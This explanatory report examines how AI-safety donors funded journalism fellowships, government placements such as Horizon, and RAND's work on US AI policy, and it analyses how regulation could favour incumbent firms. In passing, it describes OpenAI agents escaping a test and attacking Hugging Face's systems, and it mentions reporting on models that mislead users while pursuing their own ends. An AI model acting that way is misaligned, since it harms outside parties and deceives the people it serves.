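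In October 2026 Tarbell pledged to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Its first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the former hosts of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. NPR will separately receive another $250,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). NPR also has financial support from Anthropic, so it will be covering the AI debate with money from more than one interested party.

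Reporters who want to cover present harms have other funders, but the sums are smaller. In September 2026 the Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, chose nine fellows to investigate subjects such as surveillance and governments' use of AI. Each can receive up to $25,000, or $225,000 in total, according to the Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Tarbell's grant to one podcast is more than twice that total. The Pulitzer Center itself shares the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It accuses large technology companies of capturing the media with grants and promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives".

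#### Complaints about the fellowships

The best-known complaint came from OpenAI. In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that the company had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI told NBC privately that the institute helped to fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the funding, but by Tarbell's account it didn't dispute the facts of the story. It declined to comment to Tani.

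Tarbell says it never directs its fellows' assignments or angles, and chooses them for their journalism and their understanding of AI, whatever their views. Coefficient says it has no part in decisions about coverage. People at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani credits the fellows with newsworthy scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

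Tarbell's safeguards, if they work, stop a donor from ordering or suppressing a story. They can't stop the donor from paying for more AI reporters when the same money could have paid for people to cover housing or schools. As with research grants, the money can change who does the work without changing anyone's mind. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Tarbell's class grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and that NBC announced large layoffs a month after its fellow arrived.

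The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed the work of the 2025 Tarbell fellows and concluded that they amplified their donors' concerns. Yet most of the subjects it lists are present harms, including chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bias and data centres' energy use. Only one, models that mislead their users while pursuing their own ends, resembles the fear that the donors are known for. So effective-altruist money has been paying for reporting on the same harms that talk of extinction is supposed to distract people from. The review better supports a different complaint, that the grants increase negative coverage of AI, but it didn't compare the fellows with AI reporters whom Tarbell doesn't pay, who may be just as critical.

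Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary, objects to the size of the grants Tarbell makes for individual stories, in addition to its fellowships. By Dossier's calculation, these grants average more than $7,600 an article and run as high as $20,000. An investigation can take months, so the figures don't show that Tarbell overpays, but a freelance reporter would certainly notice which subject attracts grants of that size.

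Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who shares the donors' fears, wrote in a November 2025 review reproduced by Manifund that he wasn't sure AI journalism needed more investment, because there was already so much of it and more every day. If he is right, much of the coverage would have appeared without the grants.

### The open letter and the resignation

The most serious allegation about public opinion is that effective altruists secretly coordinated the calls for a slowdown in 2026. Right-wing commentators on X suspected a campaign almost as soon as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced there on 8 September that he was resigning, according to DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material*, a partisan account of the movement's network. In October The Stanford Review published an investigation that lists dozens of connections between the people involved. The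 investigation does not distinguish between shared funding, open organising and concealed coordination, which need different evidence.

**Shared funding** is the easiest to show. Encode, which helped organise the employees' open letter, has support from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has received money from both, and from Coefficient. But so few donors fund this field that two AI safety organisations chosen at random could easily share one even if nobody had planned a campaign.

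Many of the Review's other connections are more remote, such as accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, marriages and former partners. A few are weaker than they look:

- Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, the other group behind the letter, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. The *Review* adds that Longview had $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022.
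- Steven Adler, Guidelight's founder, gave money to a political committee that Anthropic indirectly finances. That donation reveals something about his politics, but the money went from him to the committee.
- The *Review* credits Tallinn with founding and leading both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Both had other founders, and the Washington Examiner names Andrew Critch as one of the fund's.

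**Open organising** describes the letter itself. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed on 28 July, asked the government to slow the automated development of AI. The Review quotes an acknowledgement of "organizational support from two independent nonprofits", and it found Encode's donors because Encode discloses them. A letter like this needs people to draft it, verify the signatures and answer reporters' questions, and campaigns of every kind pay for that work. OpenAI had already subpoenaed Encode in 2025, looking for a hidden sponsor. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had not responded since.

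**Concealed coordination** would be the most damaging, and the evidence on it concerns Coxon. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation thread. His account was less than a week old, with no followers and no earlier posts, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to Calvin and another to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Over the next two days, Fox News, CBS, MSNBC and *Wired* featured Coxon, and 27 members of Congress reposted him.

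The interview shows that Coxon had planned his own publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. Calvin and Kokotajlo, who reposted his thread, could have looked for it after reading the *Journal*, but more likely somebody had told them to expect it. If so, Coxon or someone close to him arranged the launch with sympathetic campaigners and didn't tell the public. That would be small-scale coordination, but nothing in the Review's account shows that a donor paid for it, that anyone else wrote his words, or that Dario Amodei knew of it when he published his essay four days later. Coxon also accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which would be a strange message for Anthropic to commission.

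The sequence began when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, which effective altruists could not have arranged. Their money probably had its largest effect on the speed of the response, since the letter appeared within a week of OpenAI's disclosure.

Mowshowitz, who wants AI development to slow down, offers an argument in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* against the theory that the companies were behind the warnings. He writes that the labs, and Anthropic in particular, discourage current employees from speaking publicly about extinction, so the most worried resign in order to talk, though he gives no figures for how many employees feel constrained. Still, a company that wanted its staff to spread alarm would presumably make it easy for them to speak.

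The protest group Irreplaceable comes closer to hiding its backers. It launched on 28 August and offered organisers $2,000 a week to help arrange walkouts at more than 100 colleges, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship has said publicly that the group originated there. But its website names no donors, so the students it recruits can discover its connection to the AI safety movement but not who funds it.

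### What the polls show

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It also coincided with two warnings from groups that safety donors funded, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023 and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that May, so we can't tell from Pew's numbers how much each contributed. The later figures are more informative, because Coefficient's commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 and public concern didn't rise. However, Pew's question doesn't cover people's reasons for concern,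 which could have changed while the overall level stayed the same.

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans took the danger of extinction seriously, at least when pollsters asked about it. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whose results Mowshowitz reproduces, found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", about the same as the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in the *Politico* poll. It is easy to agree with Shor's wording, since a person can think it likely that something could be a threat without expecting it to happen. Even more voters, 80%, expected AI to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. The two fears coexist, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would suggest.

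People can agree with a pollster's statements about AI without caring much about the subject. In Shor's polling, voters ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. But after Coxon's resignation, Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, which included the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon's warning and the arguments that followed it therefore seem to have raised voters' concern more than the incident that prompted them. This is the best evidence here that organised publicity can change what people worry about, but it doesn't show how much of the publicity depended on grants. Amodei's essay and President Trump's attacks on the "hoax", neither of which needed a donor, also kept the subject in the news.

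### Jobs, incidents and data centres

Fear for jobs is the most obvious rival explanation for public worry. It was common in the press before Tarbell's recent growth, and more voters in Shor's polling expected job losses than feared for humanity's survival. Some safety donors now fund work on AI's economic effects, but people can form a view about their jobs from what happens at their own workplace, without reading that work.

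Before July 2026, campaigners who warned that AI agents might escape a test and attack someone else's computers relied mostly on experiments and forecasts. After that, they could cite an attack that OpenAI had acknowledged. Donors had paid people to prepare for such an event and explain it, so the incident and the funding probably reinforced each other, and a poll taken afterwards can't separate their effects.

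Data centres are the clearest case of public anger that the safety donors did little to create. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' opposition to them helped to shape important races. Yet environmental harms of every kind had appeared in only 1.9% of the articles in the 27-country study, about a quarter as many as existential risks. Press attention may well have grown after October 2024, and some Tarbell fellows wrote about data centres' energy use. But the large safety funders put most of their money into other subjects, such as technical research and biosecurity.

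## Has philanthropic money changed what governments do?

Some donors who fear AI have paid experts to work in government offices and funded think tanks that advise officials. Any influence on government should be easier to trace than influence on public opinion, because a government decision has a date, a text and few authors.

### How to trace influence on a decision

Process tracing is a method political scientists use to find the cause of a single event when they have nothing to compare it with. The investigator lists the steps that must have happened if an explanation is true, then looks for evidence of each. If a donor changed a government decision, an investigator should be able to show four things:

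1. People the donor paid had access to the officials who decided.
2. Those people asked for something distinctive, which the officials were unlikely to think of themselves.
3. The government then did what they had asked.
4. No other explanation, such as a military rivalry or another lobby, accounts for the decision equally well.

Donors need access to influence policy, but access is weak evidence of influence, because a minister or senator meets many people and ignores most of them. Finding a donor's unusual idea in a bill is stronger evidence. Suppose an investigator initially puts the probability that a donor influenced a bill at 50%. If the bill would contain the donor's idea 80% of the time with the donor's influence and 60% of the time without it, finding the idea there raises the probability only to 57%. If the idea would instead appear just 10% of the time without the donor's influence,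 finding it raises the probability to 89%.

A donor may also change the wording or timing of a decision that officials would have made anyway. Critics usually allege a larger effect than this, but wording can matter a great deal in a technical field.

### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, pays experts in AI and biotechnology to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had previously recruited staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He explained in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) that he kept meeting technical experts who were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. Horizon gives such people about ten weeks of part-time training and introduces them to possible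 hosts. Fellows and hosts then choose each other.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 created what the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) calls a talent exchange, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and some non-profits, normally for up to two years. The borrowed employee can stay on the home organisation's payroll, and the agency may repay all, some or none of the cost. Congressional offices take fellows under House and Senate ethics rules. Under House guidance, an office may not give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsoring organisation, except by adding to the fellow's knowledge. Horizon is the sponsor of the fellows discussed here, but critics worry mainly about Horizon's donors.

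Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for its first class, in 2022. Horizon received $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. The next two largest funders, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them. Both manage accounts through which other people give, so these figures don't identify the original donors of nearly half the money.

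In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico*'s *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for *Fortune*, called this covert influence. That goes too far, because Horizon, which runs the fellowship, publishes its fellows' names and hosts. But a voter who knew that a Senate aide was a Horizon fellow would still have had to look further to learn who paid the aide's salary.

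Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he says the AI industry is inserting its staffers into Congress and calls this "a conflict of interest". His objection doesn't require proof that any fellow acted on the donors' behalf, since conflict-of-interest rules exist to prevent the temptation. But the fellows' funding came largely from a foundation rather than from AI companies, although the foundation's main donor had invested in one.

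Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. It also says that hosts direct all of the fellows' work. The placements are some evidence for this, as the Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. One helped run the health department's free Covid test programme. Still, Horizon decides whom to train and introduce to hosts, which limits the choice of fellows even for a neutral host.

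The Examiner's most suggestive example is the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in August 2025, when export controls were a priority for many effective altruists. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office co-wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The fellowship establishes access to his office, but Banks was already hawkish on China, and his office didn't reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Congress left the bill out of the final defence act in December 2025, so it didn't change the law, whatever the fellow's role.

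Other fellows worked on the donors' subjects. According to Horizon's profiles, one supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Neither profile identifies a decision that would have gone differently without the fellow.

There is better evidence that Horizon changes who works in government. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors from Founders Pledge, reports that every fellow Founders Pledge interviewed said the programme had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. Fellows have reason to speak well of a programme that paid them, and Founders Pledge wanted donors to support it. But the claim is plausible, since few Senate offices could otherwise hire a machine learning engineer.

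Horizon has kept growing. In the summer of 2026 it was recruiting for 2027, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The standard salary is now $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023, and a new senior level for people with long experience pays at least $190,000. By Horizon's count, more than 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. A notice at Rutgers University lists the White House and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) among the places where Horizon has put fellows. Yet Pete Hegseth, who heads that department, has criticised effective altruism for "sanctimonious rhetoric" that he said was meant to strong-arm the military,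 as Forlini reported.

### Who else pays for government's experts?

Private money has paid for experts in Congress for decades. Travis Moore modelled TechCongress on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation health fellowship, and the program has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation trains congressional and administration staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

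Companies and their former executives do the same. In December 2023 Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Google and Microsoft were among the companies funding AI fellows in Congress. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discusses an earlier *Politico* investigation of Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff while he worked at the White House science office, where he became chief of staff. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Stretton's objection applies to his case at least as strongly as to Horizon's.

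Congress could pay for more of this expertise itself. From 1972 until the mid-1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports and cost $22 million a year when it closed. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* cites an estimate that an equivalent would now cost nearly $100 million a year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks private fellowships do more good than harm but asks why Congress relies on them for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Legislators fear that voters already think Congress has too many staff. Donors therefore have influence partly because Congress has declined to pay for an alternative.

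### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies to tell the government about any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). They also had to report how they protected the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about a fifth of the main threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

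The RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, helped with the order. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and then worked in Biden's White House until June 2022. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on risks from advanced AI, according to a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). When Biden signed the order, Matheny was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's board. He stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, though Cruz wrote in September 2024 as if he were still a trustee.

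Bordelon reported in *Politico* in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, and that they had been particularly involved in Section 4. A RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Liberty Nation, a partisan outlet, reported that an AI researcher had told *Politico* that RAND's work was an "influence operation" because it proposed key provisions instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another spokesman, who defended RAND by saying that it exists to do research and share it. Both descriptions could be true, because think tanks exist largely to influence policy.

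RAND clearly had access, and it seems to have asked for much of what Section 4 contained. Cruz points out that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. But Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing, when officials must have been well into drafting, so his testimony may have described ideas already in the text, including some that RAND had put there. RAND's drafts would be better evidence, especially if officials copied phrases from them, but they aren't public.

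*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had already suggested 10^26 as an example threshold in July 2023. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others at institutes that Open Philanthropy funded. The figure therefore fits the idea that a network of safety researchers shaped the rule, but it doesn't show that RAND in particular was responsible, or how much of the influence came from donors rather than labs.

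Biden had other reasons to issue some kind of order. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and in July seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The order also covered discrimination, privacy, workers and immigration, which were not the safety donors' priorities. RAND probably influenced the details of Section 4 and perhaps its prominence. The grants paid for people to do that work, though Matheny's years in government would have given RAND access even without the grants.

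Cruz went much further, calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies and describing Section 4 as a plan to control speech. Open Philanthropy is not the companies' charitable arm, and Section 4, a rule about reporting training runs and test results, has little to do with controlling speech.

### A research award that worried Congress

The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets measurement standards, to develop ways of testing AI models. NIST also housed a new AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023 the Republican chairman of the House science committee, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director about the institute's plans to fund outside research. They worried that the money would go to organisations whose research lacked transparency, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers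 press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). Four subcommittee leaders, two from each party, also signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

*Politico* identified RAND as the intended recipient. The award would have used public money, so the donors' influence would have been indirect. They had helped RAND build an AI research group, which could then compete for federal funds. This is a normal aim of philanthropy, but it can turn one funder's priorities into a government's. The letter is evidence that this influence has limits, since legislators from both parties objected to the plan before the science agency had finalised it.

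Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, raised a related concern at a hearing in May 2024, asking whether the institute would focus too much on existential risk. NIST was then spending $6 million on the institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND were more than two and a half times that amount. A month before the hearing, the commerce secretary had chosen Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, as the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano was also one of the field's leading technical researchers, which is enough to explain the choice, but few people with his skills lacked connections to these donors.

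### Britain's taskforce and summit

Laurie Clarke reported in *Politico* in September 2023 that effective altruists were influencing the British government (*How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had set up a taskforce on advanced AI and would host an international summit on its dangers that November.

When Sunak's government announced the taskforce in April 2023, the stated aims were to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage businesses and public services to use the technology. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to run it. Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, had recently warned in the *Financial Times* against a race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce shifted its focus to testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Its early partners included the Center for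 AI Safety and the evaluators who later became METR, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

The change of purpose and its timing fit the charge that funding influenced policy, but other events that spring could also explain the change. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to warn about AI, and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later that month. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead the world in some field after Brexit, and no other country had yet claimed the lead in AI safety. In June the Tony Blair Institute, whose largest donor is the billionaire Oracle founder Larry Ellison, proposed a national laboratory to study and test advanced AI, so the idea of a public testing body also had supporters outside effective altruism.

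The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the summit. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Philanthropists had paid to train some of the people and build some of the organisations the taskforce relied on, though they had not funded the taskforce itself. Without this money, Sunak could still have held a summit, but the institute would probably have found it harder to start testing models so quickly.

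### Chip export controls

US officials had their own strong motive for restricting chip exports. In October 2022 the Biden administration limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, officially to slow China's military development. Many effective altruists supported the controls because they feared that China would build dangerous AI with fewer safeguards.

The donors had unusually close connections to this policy. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the think tank's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET researchers published detailed work on the chip supply chain and how to restrict it. While Matheny was at the White House, he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. *Semafor* later called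 Buchanan one of the key architects of the controls.

However, the documents weaken one part of the Examiner's case. Georgetown University kept Buchanan on its payroll, but the government reimbursed it for his salary every month. Buchanan says he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff and followed all ethics rules. The Examiner also notes that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. But Open Philanthropy started funding CSET in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so a wish to help the company can't explain the original grants.

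National security explains the main decision at least as well. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American chip technology and pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on such equipment. Security concerns are enough to explain why officials wanted restrictions, though CSET's research may have helped them decide which machines and chips to restrict.

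By October 2023, several think tanks with effective-altruist connections wanted tighter chip controls, Matsakis reported. That month Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told staff that their analyses had "informed new export controls". He had reasons to tell staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from making a minor contribution to choosing the rule.

A later rule looks more like the work of AI safety researchers. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued worldwide controls on model weights as well as chips. They applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the executive order. A purely military policy could also protect weights from Chinese spies, but people worried about frontier models in particular were more likely to propose that threshold. Anthropic separately lobbied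 for strong controls, which makes it harder to say whose advice mattered.

### What survived January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed regular reporting for models above the 10^26 threshold but had not finished the rule. In April 2024, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider something more permanent, but Congress had not passed a law to replace it.

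The reversal continued in May, when the administration said it would rescind the worldwide chip controls before companies had to comply with most of them. In June it renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on American competitiveness, though the centre kept working with companies on model testing. Many of the older restrictions on sales to China remained, even after Trump agreed in December to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The policies with the most support from national-security officials thus lasted better than those that depended more on AI safety advocates, which suggests the donors' network had more effect on the rules that did not last.

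The new Labour government kept the British institute after the 2024 election, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Exemptions from normal civil service pay limits help the institute recruit experts without a donor paying their salaries. The 10^26 figure also remains in use, in California's 2025 law on frontier models. Former fellows who take permanent government jobs can also stay on after a president leaves office.

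In May 2026 Trump came close to reviving some of Biden's approach. Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) described an order under consideration that would have created a joint government and industry group. The safety donors had little standing with this administration, so their grants are unlikely to explain its interest. Officials facing more capable models may turn to similar policies regardless of who funds the think tanks.

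Trump then backed away from the order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played key roles in lobbying Trump not to sign it. They had access to him and a specific request, which he granted. His own dislike of regulation might explain the decision instead, but he had been close enough to signing that they thought it worth trying to stop him.

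## How could AI regulation favour incumbents, and do current laws do so?

David Sacks opposes AI regulation partly because he thinks it would protect Anthropic. In August 2026 he again accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of regulatory capture, arguing that only Anthropic could easily follow the strict rules it wants. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn (2026) reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Both men are interested parties, but they disagree partly about which firms have to pay for a rule and how the cost changes with the size of the firm.

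### Fixed costs and thresholds

Some compliance work costs a small company about as much as it does a large one. Each has to write a safety plan, pay lawyers and file reports, however many customers it has. If this costs $2 million a year, it takes 10% of revenue at a firm with sales of $20 million, which might have to drop a product to pay for it. At a firm with sales of $20 billion, it takes 0.01%.

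If the law applies only to firms with revenue above $500 million, the $20 million firm pays nothing. A firm just over the threshold pays 0.4% of its revenue, which is 40 times the giant's share but still small. The threshold therefore protects start-ups but slightly disadvantages mid-sized challengers, the firms most likely to take customers from the leaders. If compliance cost ten times as much, the firm just over the threshold would pay 4% and the giant 0.1%, and the disadvantage would start to matter.

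Compliance is also cheap compared with building a frontier model. Performing 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would cost roughly $140 million on rented Nvidia H100 chips, assuming each costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. A company that can raise that much can probably find another $2 million for compliance. Amodei told his critics that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. It suits him to blame computing costs rather than regulation, but these figures support his claim for companies that train frontier models from scratch. The claim is not supported for the many smaller firms that adapt someone else's model, because they may spend more on legal bills than on computing.

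### Raising rivals' costs

A company may want a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained why this can work better than predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out, in the hope of earning the money back later. Competitors whose costs have gone up cut their output immediately, so the leader can raise its price or take more of the market even if nobody goes out of business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors and costs the leader almost nothing.

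In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × s))

where ΔMC is the increase in what it costs the small firms to produce one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The other two terms are elasticities: ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which the small firms increase their output. The rule is profitable for the dominant firm if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

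Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and s is 2. The amount in the outer brackets is then 2.25. A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $4, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own cost per unit.

AI laws differ from this example because most of the costs they impose don't grow with sales. A safety plan costs the same for a thousand customers as for a million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which do grow with sales. A fixed cost gives a competitor no direct reason to raise its prices, so it helps the leader mainly by driving competitors out of the market or keeping them from entering.

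Exempting small firms has an even larger effect. If the law doesn't apply to them, ΔMC is zero, so the price doesn't rise and the dominant firm pays the cost of complying. A company seeking an advantage over start-ups would have no reason to lobby for such a law unless it expected legislators to lower the threshold later. It might still support the law to hurt another large lab that had done less safety work and would have to spend more to catch up.

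### Licences, standards and liability

A licence can limit entry even when the fee is small, because the applicant has to wait. Sacks predicts that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that license American drivers, would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A frontier lab could keep selling its old model while it waited. A start-up with nothing to sell, spending $5 million a month, would need $30 million to survive a six-month queue.

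Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite all the rules they must follow. But we can't tell from that figure how many there would be with fewer rules, and a restaurant is much cheaper to open than a frontier lab. Kahn accepts that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but his better argument is that the public may gain more from safe food than it loses in competition.

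Standards can favour the companies whose practices they are based on. If a law tells developers to follow industry best practice, the leading labs may already comply, while a competitor with a different method has to switch or prove that its own is as good. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the frontier firms' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, and counts this as a reason for regulating those firms first. Good practice may spread this way, but so would habits that merely suit the leading firms. A rule that specifies the required result is therefore less likely to harm competition than one that prescribes a method.

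Liability for misuse falls hardest on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block a customer or fix a fault. Ball points out that an open-weight developer often can't monitor use and can't guarantee that its safeguards will last. If courts held both kinds of developer responsible for everything users did, a closed model would be far easier to insure. The heavier burden on open-weight developers isn't necessarily unfair, since having less control over a model also makes it riskier. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but said that could change.

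His own proposal would let developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies, in return for protection from lawsuits over users' misuse. Several bodies would compete, partly on cost, which might keep oversight affordable for small firms. If it didn't, the large labs would get legal protection that their smaller competitors could not afford.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

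AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The nearest well-studied case is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what organisations may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It covers companies of any size, anywhere in the world, that serve people in the EU.

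#### Website suppliers

Websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average site used about 15% fewer suppliers than before. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of that date, so the law is by far the most likely cause.

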